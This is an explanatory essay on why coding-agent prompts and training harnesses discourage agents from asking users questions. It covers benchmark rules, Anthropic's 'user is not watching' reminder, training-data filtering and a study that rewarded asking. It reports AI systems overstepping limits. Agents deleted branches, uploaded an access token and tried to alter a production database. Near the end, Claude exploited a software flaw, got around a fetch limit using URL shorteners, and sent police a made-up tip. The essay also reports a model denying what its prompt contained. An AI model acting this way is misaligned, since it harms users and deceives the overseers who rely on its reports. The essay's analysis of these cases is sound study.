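| Gemini CLI, non-interactive, from nilenso | None | Written for runs with no user |

Two sentences in Cursor's prompt match reminders in OpenAI's guide, and they are too long and the match too exact to be a coincidence. OpenAI promoted the reminders with a SWE-bench score, so the benchmark helped to spread them even if OpenAI didn't write them for it. It is less certain who copied whom, because nilenso's copy of the Cursor prompt is from ten months after the guide. OpenAI also worked with Cursor on prompting GPT-5 and credits that work for one of its coding tips, so ideas went both ways.

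Crush's prompt shows that developers also borrow from one another. It tells the model to be ambitious in new projects and "surgical" in existing code, and not to change filenames or variables unnecessarily. Codex's prompt gives the same advice in very similar words. Crush's section on proactiveness tells the model to explain first when the user asks how to approach something, and not to surprise the user. An older Claude Code prompt has a section with the same name and the same two points. Crush's developers evidently had good examples of both attitudes available, but the ban on questions isn't in the passages that match either prompt.

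The quoted product prompts don't repeat the most explicit benchmark rules, or paraphrase them closely enough to suggest copying. Those rules are OpenHands' "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP" and WebArena's instruction not to ask the user any question. The documented source of the products' rules is earlier instructions to persist and work autonomously, which OpenAI itself made stricter in its advice for GPT-5 by adding "don't ask". OpenAI may have had benchmark scores in mind, but the reason it gives is that some developers want fewer questions.

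#### Reasons to write such a rule anyway

Developers had practical reasons to discourage questions, whether or not they had read a benchmark prompt. One is that many agents have nobody to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 73% of nearly a million tool calls sampled from the company's public API appeared to involve a person in some way. The other 27% had no apparent human involvement, and the true share is probably higher, because the model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly classified them as involving a person. Some of these calls came from evaluations rather than real work. Even so, there must be many scheduled jobs and scripts in which a question would get no reply, which is enough to explain Gemini CLI's non-interactive rule.

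Users also complain about needless questions. In a post on Cursor's forum, *The agent always asks me if I make changes to the code*, someone says that when they ask the agent to modify code, it analyses the problem and then asks whether to make the changes. They want to know how to stop this and whether each "yes" counts as a premium query, in which case the questions would waste money as well as time.

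OpenAI's guides describe the same annoyance. The GPT-5.1 block says it is "very bad" to leave users hanging so that they have to write "please do it", and Crush forbids the model from stopping with a promise of what it will do next. These complaints about redundant permission requests and early endings justify an instruction such as "if the user asked for a change, make it". But a ban on "questions" also stops the model from asking which date format the user needs, and the complaints don't justify that.

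Independent need therefore explains why these rules exist better than it explains why they are so broad. They may be broad partly because "don't ask questions" is shorter than a rule that separates useful questions from useless ones, which takes several sentences in OpenAI's later guides.

### How often Claude Code asks, and how often users interrupt

Anthropic's study of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, published on 18 February 2026, provides some evidence on whether users mostly find questions a nuisance. If they did, we might expect a product that encourages questions to have trouble with its users. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

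Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also approved all actions automatically more often, in more than 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic suggests this is because users stop checking every step as they gain experience and instead watch for problems. Automatic approval applies to permission requests, so we can't infer that experienced users want fewer clarifying questions.

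Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops and interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude took too long, froze or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
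| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of the stops were for approval, the kind of question the Cursor user complained about. At least 60% were about what the user wanted or something only the user could supply, counting choices between approaches, vague requests and credentials. A general ban on questions would have removed these along with the requests for approval. But the table probably leaves out most of the harness's own permission prompts, because those pause a turn without ending it, so users probably saw more requests for approval than it shows.

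Asking questions didn't prevent long stretches of independent work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. Newer models and a better product could explain that even if clarifying questions contributed nothing.

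Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the prompt is only part of the reason for these figures. Features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude plans before it edits, may also raise the number of questions. The study doesn't establish that Claude asked at the right moments, and Anthropic concedes some questions may have been unnecessary. Claude may also have asked too few questions, since nearly a third of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, and in some of those cases it could probably have asked first.

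## Why do some Claude prompts say the user is not watching?

Anthropic recommends telling some Claude models that the user is not watching because this makes them less likely to stop partway through a long job. The statement is true when a script runs the job overnight, but by late July 2026 a user had found it in Claude Code's prompt while they were at the keyboard and able to answer questions.

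### Turns that end on a promise

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which can work on a single task for hours or days. It published a prompting guide alongside the model, according to ZR Research's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's guide, also titled *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, warns that the model occasionally stops too early when it is deep into a long session. It may announce a step ("I'll now run X") without making the tool call, or ask permission when it already has what it needs to proceed.

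Both kinds of message end the turn. In an overnight job nobody is there to type "continue", so an agent working on the export ticket might find the right function, write "I'll now update the date format", and stop without changing the code.

Anthropic offers a short reminder to add to prompts for "autonomous pipelines". It begins "You are operating autonomously" and says the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". It tells the model to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request. It also tells the model to check its last paragraph before ending its turn and, if that paragraph is a plan, a question or a promise, to do the work instead.

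The next guide, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, treats early stopping as less unusual and changes the heading from "Rare cases of early stopping" to "Finish the whole task". Anthropic recommends the reminder for complex asynchronous work, where the user starts a job and reads the result later. But it says that stopping for a "go ahead" suits pair programming and other work that involves a person.

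### How the reminder changed

| Part of the reminder | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's presence | Not watching, can't answer mid-task | Same wording |
| Reversible actions that follow from the request | Proceed without asking | Same wording |
| Reasons to stop partway | None listed here | Destructive actions and "genuine scope changes the user must decide" |
| Asking permission before doing the work | Wrong "after already discussing with the user" | Wrong, with no such condition |
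| The user describes a problem, asks a question or thinks out loud | Not covered | Report an assessment and don't fix anything until asked |
| The last paragraph is a plan, question or promise | Do that work now | The same, and also retry after errors, find missing information and don't stop because the session is long |
| When to end the turn | The task is complete, or the model needs input only the user can provide | Same wording |
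| Commands that change the system, such as restarts | Not covered | Check that the evidence supports that specific action |

Most of what the Fable 5.1 version adds was already in the Fable 5 guide. That guide gave the advice about questions and system commands in a separate block, and it told developers to pair the reminder with an instruction on when to pause. The Fable 5.1 version puts all of this in one place, which is an improvement because a developer who copies only one block now gets the exceptions too.

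The new version is stricter in one respect. The old one only discouraged asking permission for something the model and user had already discussed. The new one also rules out asking for the first time, unless the action is destructive or changes the scope of the task.

### Why a statement about the user works

Anthropic writes that the opening sentence, about the user not watching, "carries much of the effect", and advises developers to keep it as written. The words about the user are in the second sentence, though. Anthropic gives no measurements of the size of the effect.

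Some prompts probably say the user is not watching because models can draw their own conclusions from that fact. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving the reason for an instruction, because Claude can generalise from it. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, says the company now tries to steer Fable models through context instead of hard rules.

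This would also explain the reminder's main side effect, which is that it can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. The reminder's example questions, "Want me to…?" and "Shall I…?", are permission requests, but the reason it gives, that the user can't answer questions, applies equally to "Should the dates be day-first?" Anthropic acknowledges this side effect and tells developers to check the trade-off on their own tasks.

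The model may still stop for input that only the user can provide, such as the date format London needs. But the Fable 5.1 version also tells the model to gather missing information itself, and the code contains a plausible format. A model that assumes nobody can answer will probably choose 2026-03-04 without treating the missing format as a reason to stop.

Anthropic also recommends a second block, about the scope of the work, which leaves a little more room for questions. For developers who are short of space, Anthropic recommends only the first block.

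The timing of the reminder also matters. In the Fable 5 guide, Anthropic suggests giving the model a harder task than usual and letting it ask clarifying questions before it starts. The harness can still use the reminder if it adds it after the user has answered and left. If the reminder is in the system prompt from the beginning, the model has no chance to ask questions before reading that nobody can answer them.

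### The same paragraph in Claude Code

In *Proceed Without Asking*, Elliot Milco describes a week of growing frustration with Claude Code, which kept starting work Milco hadn't asked for or approved and made gross errors by reading too much into prompts. When Milco tried to find out why, the agent produced a paragraph from its system prompt. The paragraph's five sentences match the opening of the Fable 5.1 reminder word for word.

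Milco's harness was in manual mode by default, which requires the user to approve any action that no rule allows. The harness would therefore wait for Milco to answer a permission request, even though its prompt told the model that Milco couldn't answer questions.

Milco then asked Claude on a work account whether its prompt contained the section, and Claude denied it. A search of the Claude Code program file found the text in two places. The post includes the search command, so other users can check their own copies.

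#### What Milco showed and what Milco guessed

The program file is good evidence that Anthropic shipped the paragraph. The evidence that the paragraph was active in Milco's own sessions is less direct, because it comes from Claude's account of its prompt, and models can make such things up. But Claude is very unlikely to have invented the sentences it quoted, because they matched text in the program and Anthropic later published them.

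Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know when Claude Code inserts the paragraph. Milco inferred that it depends on unspecified settings, and guessed that Anthropic might withhold it from enterprise accounts or be running an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. But the comparison between the two accounts is weak evidence, because Claude may have been wrong when it denied having the section.

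The prompt may also depend on the model. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports captures of the prompt that Claude Code sends to each model. Opus 4.8 got 830 words with the memory feature on and 514 with it off, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 got 2,094. Milco doesn't name the model used on either account, so the two accounts could have received different prompts just because they used different models.

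Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Milco in public. It could easily settle the matter by publishing the prompt. Willison (2026) notes that the company publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps, including past changes, but not Claude Code's.

Milco also didn't test whether the paragraph caused the trouble, for example by running the same requests with and without it. It is a plausible cause, because it tells the model to act without asking. But Anthropic's guide says Fable 5 can occasionally take unrequested actions anyway, such as drafting an email.

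#### Which came first

The paragraph seems to have been in Claude Code before it was in the Fable 5.1 guide. Milco's copy already has the sentence about destructive actions and the stricter line on permission, neither of which is in the June reminder. The Fable 5.1 guide refers to test features of Anthropic's API with August dates in their names, so that version of the guide is later than Milco's post. Anthropic may have written the paragraph for Claude Code and later published it in the guide, or taken both versions from an internal draft.

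### True in a script, false at the keyboard

In a headless job, the statement that the user is not watching is accurate and useful. Unlike OpenHands' capitalised ban on asking for help, it tells the model why it shouldn't ask, so the model can choose a cautious option and explain its assumption at the end.

When the user is watching, a prompt that says otherwise misleads the model about the fact that matters most when it decides whether to ask a question. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, by contrast, tells users "You're part of this loop too" and says they can interrupt at any point to redirect Claude or give it more context. They can still do so when the prompt says they are not watching, but they have to notice a wrong assumption without a question from Claude to alert them.

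Users find it hard to supply some of what they know in advance. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* includes a category of things so obvious to the user that they would never write them down, though they would recognise them on sight. Day-first dates are probably in that category for the person who sends exports to London. The guide describes discovering such gaps before, during and after the work, but discovering them during the work is hard if the model thinks nobody can answer.

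King and Flanigan's agents did much worse when the only reply they got was that the user was not available. The user really was unavailable in that test, but an agent that wrongly believes this could lose as much performance with the user present. That effect has not been measured here.

#### The case for using it anyway

The paragraph makes some sense even in an interactive product. A user who starts a long task and goes to lunch can lose an hour if the model stops to ask "Shall I apply this?" It is then true that the user is "not watching in real time", but still false that the user "cannot answer", since they will answer eventually.

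Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so an agent that acted without asking would usually have done what the user wanted. But that figure covers prompts from the harness. It doesn't apply to clarifying questions such as "Which date format do you need?", which users can't answer with a yes.

The rare mistakes can also be serious. In Anthropic's internal log of incidents, one agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to a model taking initiative the user didn't intend, and links the pattern to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The incidents therefore aren't evidence against the paragraph itself, but they do show a limit of its exception for destructive actions,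 since a model that has misread an instruction may think the user has already asked for the deletion.

Claude Code also reduces interruptions through auto mode, which became the default on most plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

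Anthropic tested auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, attacks by internal and outside teams, and data from real sessions, and found that it matched or beat manual review on every measure. This weakens the case for using the paragraph in attended sessions, because auto mode removes many permission requests without telling the model anything false. Auto mode relies on the user being available when something goes wrong. But it doesn't stop the model from writing "Shall I apply this?" unprompted.

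A plain instruction could deal with that. One sample prompt in Anthropic's general advice tells Claude to make changes by default instead of only suggesting them, without mentioning where the user is. But it also tells Claude to infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear, which would again produce the wrong date format.

### Telling the model who is there

Milco's fix was to add a section to `CLAUDE.md`, a file of the user's own instructions that Claude Code reads. In it, Milco quotes the paragraph, cancels all of it, and writes that the user is watching and can answer at any moment. The model then has two contradictory accounts of whether the user is watching. It may well follow Milco's, which is more specific and explains why the other is wrong, but the post gives no results.

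The new section also requires the model to leave to the user every technical decision with more than one defensible answer. Taken literally, that includes variable names. Correcting only the false statement would have been a smaller change and would have left the model free to make routine choices.

A better solution is for the harness to report whether the user is present. In *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)*, a third party's reconstruction of part of Claude Code, the harness can report to the model whether the terminal is the window in use. If it isn't, the model should assume that the user is away and act more independently; otherwise, it should be more collaborative. This signal is crude, since a user reading documentation in another window may still be at the computer, but it is much better than a fixed statement that is wrong for the whole session.

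Anthropic's API could also support this. The Fable 5.1 guide describes a test feature for instructions that last only until the next user message, and tool results count as user messages here. Anthropic suggests using it for other reminders, such as one to request several files at once. A harness could use it to attach a note to each set of results saying whether the user is there, and only the latest note would reach the model. An agent could then ask about the date format at 5 p.m., while the user is still there, but at midnight make a guess and record it.

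### Guides for newer models

Anthropic still gives advice about early stopping for newer models. *Prompting best practices* lists a guide for Claude Fable 5.2 that covers finishing long tasks, approvals and "caution that builds up". The list doesn't explain that last phrase, but it seems to describe a model becoming more hesitant as a session goes on. The guide for the smaller Haiku 5.5 covers early stopping in long agent prompts, and the one for Sonnet 5.5 covers initiative and scope.

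The list doesn't show whether Anthropic still recommends telling Fable 5.2 that the user is not watching. But it mentions advice on prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models, so developers who copied the reminder in the summer have a reason to retest it.

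## How do these prompts get into training?

Developers train many coding agents on runs from benchmark harnesses such as OpenHands and SWE-agent, where nobody can answer the agent's questions. They have two main ways to do this. In imitation training, a team records runs by a capable model, usually keeps those that passed the tests, and trains another model to copy them. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained works in the harness and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in runs that passed.

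With both methods, the model learns how to act after reading the harness's prompt, but normally not to recite it. Several public datasets include OpenHands' system prompt, which tells the agent to consult the user in some situations. The ban on asking for human help is instead in the scripted reply, so a record can contain it only if the agent wrote to the user during the run.

### Copying recorded runs

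*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes an early example of how training on a few hundred runs can noticeably change an agent's behavior. The team ran existing models in OpenHands on GitHub tasks and kept 491 runs that passed. Training on those runs raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%, and in most cases the trained models got stuck in loops less often.

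Researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The training works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model reads the record up to some point and predicts the next token, and training makes the recorded token more likely. The team decides which tokens count. In symbols, training minimises

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the t-th token in the record, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model is trained to produce and 0 for tokens that serve only as context. A token with a mask of 0 is still included in x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ for every later prediction, so it can affect everything the model learns from the rest of the run.

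| Part of the record | Who wrote it | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and task prompt | Harness | Context only |
| Thoughts and tool calls | Model | Learned |
| Tool results | Harness | Context only |
| A question in plain text | Model | Learned, if the run survives filtering |
| The scripted reply | Harness | Context only |
| The action after the reply | Model | Learned |

*R2E-Gym* (2025) describes training on "agent thoughts and actions". *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) excludes tool outputs so that training focuses on choosing actions.

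If an agent asks about the date format, gets the scripted reply, guesses correctly and passes, the student learns to ask that question and then carry on without an answer. *DeNovoSWE* (2026), which trains agents to write whole repositories, masks responses that led to failed tool calls, so the student reads those mistakes without learning to make them. Masking useless questions in the same way might prevent this, but the student would then have no examples of asking.

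The student also learns from runs in which the agent asks no questions. Wherever the agent could have written to the user, the record has a tool call instead, and the student learns to predict that call. A 60-turn run gives it 60 examples of continuing without asking. These examples probably affect the student more than the scripted reply, which many runs may never trigger.

### Learning from passed tests

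Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it doesn't need recordings of a teacher. The model attempts a task several times. The harness runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the model's actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and its actions in the others less likely. The prompts and tool results are again context.

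According to Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, this is much harder to run than imitation, because the latest version of the model has to keep producing new attempts during training. Imitation needs only saved runs and a standard training setup. Some projects use both. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes collecting between 3 and 12 attempts at each issue, with a reward signal for each, for later filtering and training.

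Training can discourage questions even if the reward doesn't explicitly penalize them, because in a harness with no user, a question uses up a step and returns no information. Suppose a model attempts the export ticket from earlier ten times. Nine attempts use 2026-03-04 and fail, and one happens to choose day-first dates and passes. Training then makes day-first dates more likely, which may be wrong for the next customer. An attempt that asked which format the user needed would still have had to guess.

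Elfeki and colleagues criticise current training for not penalising an agent for "confidently solving the wrong problem". This is slightly unfair, since a wrong guess does fail the test. But asking isn't rewarded either, so the model can only learn to guess better.

### What the released datasets contain

Nebius, a cloud company, compares its release with several earlier ones, including the runs from *SWE-smith* (2025), which used SWE-agent with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes an even larger dataset, CoderForge-Preview.

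| Dataset | Harness | Model that produced the runs | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | OpenHands | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6,055 | 491 |
| R2E-Gym | Minimal harness built on OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,321 | 3,321 |
| SWE-smith | SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 49,897 | 21,513 |
| Kwai-Klear's runs on SWE-smith tasks | A variant of mini-SWE-agent | Unknown | 65,994 | 65,994 |
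| Nebius | OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 32,161 |
| SWE-ZERO, from Ludwig and colleagues | OpenHands, without running the project's code | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 300,000 | Not reported |
| SWE-HERO, from Ludwig and colleagues | OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 13,200 | Includes failures |
| CoderForge-Preview | OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 258,000 | 155,000 |

Qwen 3 Coder produced nearly 640,000 of these runs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it asked no questions at any level of encouragement, so the runs may contain very few questions regardless of the prompt. Ludwig and colleagues warn that their agents probably inherit the teacher's "biases, stylistic preferences, or systemic errors". A model trained on such runs could therefore learn not to ask questions even if no prompt told it not to.

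Other teams used different teacher models in 2026. *SWE-Next* describes training on 3,700 selected runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, in a harness based on R2E-Gym's. *DeNovoSWE* describes training on about 11,000 OpenHands runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

#### The prompts are in the records

According to the dataset page *SWE rebench openhands trajectories*, each of Nebius' records holds the complete conversation: the system prompt, the model's messages, any user messages and the tool results. The sample records start with OpenHands' system prompt, as do those in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-SFT-SWE-v3*. A mini-SWE-agent record should contain the one-command rule, since that program keeps its full history.

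*Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints in full the OpenHands prompts it used. (This is a different team from the Wang and Li who introduced OpenHands.) The system prompt has no rule against asking the user. It tells the agent to consult the user before building test infrastructure, and to check the project's ignore file or ask the user if unsure about committing certain files. After a major problem, the agent should "propose a new plan and confirm with the user". The description of the `finish` tool also lets the agent stop because of missing information and put follow-up questions in its closing message.

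The task prompt that comes next makes this advice hard to follow. It requires "ONE AND ONLY ONE FUNCTION CALL PER MESSAGE", and the four available tools are for running commands, thinking, editing files and finishing. The agent can consult the user only by breaking the format or ending the run.

In an example from the same paper, an agent being tested on a Django task finds that pytest, a common testing tool, isn't installed. The system prompt tells it to consult the user if the environment isn't set up for running tests. Instead, the agent tries one test command after another until the harness stops it for looping. In the excerpts from a successful run on the same task, the agent doesn't consult the user either.

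A student model trained on many runs like the successful one could learn to carry on without asking, even when the prompt says "consult with the user". That might be harder to fix than a model that obeys a ban on asking, because a developer can delete the ban, but adding new invitations to ask won't help if the model has learned to ignore them.

#### Nobody has published a count of the questions

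Nebius reports the average length of its runs (64.3 turns) and how many useful tests the agent wrote, but not how often the agent wrote to the user. The format of the runs would make these messages fairly easy to count. Tool results have their own label, so any user message after the task is probably an automatic reply to the model's message just before it. Someone would still have to separate questions from announcements that the work is done, because OpenHands answers both in the same way.

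The count would be harder in the text format that Wang and colleagues print, because tool results also arrive as user messages. Without a count, OpenHands' all-caps instruction not to ask the user could be in thousands of training records or almost none.

### How filtering removes questions

Keeping only successful runs makes questions rarer if the runs that contain them pass less often. Suppose a team records 100 runs. Ten contain a useless question and pass 40% of the time, and the other 90 pass 50% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

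- Runs with a question that pass: 10 × 0.40 = 4
- Runs without one that pass: 90 × 0.50 = 45
- Share of the kept runs with a question: 4 ÷ 49 = 8.2%

If the student asks at this new rate and the pass rates stay the same, a second round of recording and filtering lowers the share to about 6.6%. Each round multiplies the odds of a question by 0.8 (0.40 ÷ 0.50), so it would take 11 rounds to get below 1%.

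Few teams run that many rounds. Wang and colleagues used three. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* reports that adding 868 successful runs by its own trained model to the original 491 was ineffective. A success filter alone would therefore remove questions slowly.

At the same pass rates, reinforcement learning also weakly discourages questions. The average pass rate is 49%, so runs with a question do 9 points worse than average and runs without one do 1 point better. But reinforcement learning can repeat this effect over many more updates.

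Runs in which the agent asks a question may pass less often only because agents ask more on hard tasks. In that case, the filter removes questions because those tasks usually fail. A team can reduce this effect by keeping the same number of successful runs from every task.

#### Filters on format are harsher

Ludwig and colleagues discard any run in which the agent does not make exactly one tool call per turn. A plain question in OpenHands contains no tool call. If all ten questions in the example were plain messages, this filter would cut their share from 10% to zero, removing the four runs that passed as well as the six that failed.

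The rule is meant to teach correct tool use, and its effect on questions is probably accidental. Ludwig and colleagues also discard runs that change no code, which would remove a run where the agent explored the files and then used `finish` to ask for missing information. They applied these filters to SWE-HERO but kept runs that failed the tests, because the dataset was small. The dataset can therefore include runs where the agent guessed wrong, but not runs where it just asked a question.

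*SWE-Critix* similarly dropped very long runs and runs with no submitted patch before training a verifier, a model that judges whether a run succeeded. The verifier's training data therefore contains no runs in which an agent was right to stop and ask. The verifier might well reject such runs too if another team used it to choose training data.

#### Filling the gap without a question

Success filters also tend to remove the tasks where asking the user would have helped most, since an agent working alone usually fails them. Wang and colleagues keep some of these tasks by adding hints. When a run fails, they give another model the correct patch and a compressed record of the run, and that model writes a short hint. They add the hint to the task, run the agent again and train on the successful attempts.

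In one example, a user of the data library pandas asks for a new argument called `suffixes`. The hint gives the required name, `result_names`, and the argument's default values. An agent could hardly guess that name from the request, but a maintainer could have supplied it in one reply. With the hint, the agent can pass, and the student gets a good example of the coding but no example of noticing that the name was in doubt or asking about it.

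### The Codex prompt that got shorter

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their training runs, so the evidence about their models is much less direct. nilenso noticed that OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex, a model specialised for coding, has none of the sections on autonomy and ambition in the GPT-5.2 prompt. It is also half as long. OpenAI's release notes describe the Codex model as made for long-running tasks. nilenso concludes that OpenAI "very likely" used reinforcement learning to train the behaviour into the model, so it no longer needed the instructions.

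This is plausible. A model that has learned to finish long jobs doesn't need a reminder in every prompt. But there are several other reasons why OpenAI might have removed the text:

- OpenAI may have found that a shorter prompt worked better, as it later did in some of its own coding runs.
- A model trained mainly for coding may need less instruction of every kind. Half of the prompt went, so the cut wasn't specific to autonomy.
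- OpenAI may have moved some instructions elsewhere. According to nilenso, Anthropic did this with Claude Code's section on proactiveness, which it split up among the descriptions of various tools.
- The old instructions may have made the new model too persistent.

nilenso's author concedes that outsiders can't see this training and that it is hard to separate its effects from the prompt's. The next prompt, for GPT-5.3-Codex, also describes the model and user as sharing a workspace and collaborating, so OpenAI wasn't simply moving towards more autonomy.

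Even if nilenso's inference is right, it is about persistence, since the autonomy passages nilenso quotes don't forbid questions. Trinh and colleagues later got GPT-5.5, a newer model, to ask far more questions in Codex, so OpenAI's training hadn't removed that model's ability to ask.

A fairly simple experiment would tell us more. Researchers could give vague tasks to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, each with and without the autonomy section, and have a simulated user answer the models' questions. If GPT-5.2-Codex absorbed the section in training, adding it to the prompt should change GPT-5.2-Codex's behaviour much less than GPT-5.2's.

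### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, to ask questions. They trained it on tasks from HiL-Bench, each of which has several gaps that the model can fill only by asking. The model worked in SWE-agent and had the `ask_human()` tool. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 120 software tasks and another on 120 database tasks, with 30 test tasks for each.

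The reward for a run was:

R = 0.3 × (questions that hit a gap) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (gaps found ÷ gaps in the task)

An agent that asks nothing scores 0. In a task with five gaps, an agent that asks five questions and finds four of the gaps scores 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. An agent that needs 50 questions to find the same four scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, which is worse than asking nothing.

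The formula still rewards asking when in doubt. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a wasted question subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected score if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. A busy user would probably want a higher threshold, which a developer could set by increasing the penalty.

| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | After training on the same kind of task |
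|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% |
| Databases | Solved in at least one of three attempts | 11% | 24% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% |
| Software | Solved in at least one of three attempts | 1% | 7% |

The model solved more tasks even though the reward didn't count passing tests. There were only 30 test tasks of each kind, and the model solved only about two more of the software tasks, so the change in Ask-F1 is the stronger result.

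Some of the skill also carried over from one kind of task to the other. Training only on software tasks raised Ask-F1 on database tasks from 18% to 30%, and training only on database tasks raised it on software tasks from 4% to 12%. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules specific to one subject.

Part of what carried over may instead be the simpler lesson that using the question tool helps, since both kinds of task use the same tool and always have missing information. To rule that out, the researchers would need to include tasks with nothing missing, where a good agent should ask no questions.

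Elfeki and colleagues cite one earlier project that trained language models to write clarifying questions and another that used reinforcement learning on tasks with several hidden gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI have also deliberately made some of their models more likely to ask questions. Training in harnesses without a user doesn't necessarily determine how a finished model behaves, because a developer can add other training that rewards questions.

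### Does the habit outlast the rule?

If a model was trained with a rule against asking the user questions, it may still not ask after a developer removes the rule from the prompt. None of the studies described here tests this directly, but some provide indirect evidence.

There is good theoretical reason to expect some persistence. In both training methods, the model learns which action to take given everything before it, including the prompt. If half the training runs had a rule against asking and the other half had a user who answered, the model could learn to ask only when a user is there. But if every run has the same rule, or no run has a user present, "don't ask" fits the training data as well as "don't ask when told not to", and the model has no examples from which to learn that the rule or the user's absence is the reason for not asking.

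Wang and colleagues found evidence that behaviour can persist after the text that prompted it is removed. Their Qwen model produced many of its training runs with hints but had none in the final test, where it solved 51.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 44.0% for a model trained with ordinary success filtering. They attribute the improvement to strategies the model learned from the hinted runs, such as reusing existing code instead of rewriting it. A hint differs from a rule against asking the user because it changes from task to task and helps the agent succeed, so the result shows only that this kind of carry-over is possible.

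Qwen 3 Coder did not ask questions even when encouraged to. This is also consistent with a lasting habit from training, but nobody outside its developer knows which prompts were used to train it.

Other results suggest that prompts keep much of their influence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked far more often when the wording was firmer. Ludwig and colleagues provide a closer parallel, though with a different rule. The agent isn't allowed to run Python code in their SWE-ZERO runs, but it can test its work in their SWE-HERO runs. A 32B model trained on the first set and then the second solved 57.7% of SWE-bench Verified when it couldn't run code and 62.2% when it could, so the earlier training under a ban evidently didn't stop it from using tests later. But it had also trained on 13,000 runs without the ban, and a model trained only in harnesses with no user has had no comparable training in asking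 questions.

SWE-agent's developers recognise the broader problem of overfitting a model to one harness, which means teaching it habits that suit only that harness. They recommend mini-SWE-agent to teams that want to avoid this in training. Its small set of tools should help avoid habits such as relying on a particular file editor. It wouldn't help with the habit of not asking questions, because mini-SWE-agent has no user to answer them either.

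A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks in the same harness, with no user to answer questions. Only one copy would have a rule against asking. The researchers would then remove the rule, add a simulated user, and give both copies a mix of vague and complete tasks. If the copy trained with the rule asked fewer useful questions, the rule's wording would have had a lasting effect. If both copies asked equally few useful questions, the missing user would be the likelier cause, and rewording the training prompts would do little good. A third copy, trained with a user who answers, would show how far better training could prevent the habit of not asking.

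## When should an agent stop and ask instead?

An agent that doesn't stop can do worse things than pick the wrong date format. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from 9 October, describes actions Claude took during testing and everyday use at the company, some of them on US government websites. They fall into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
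- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one unusual case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

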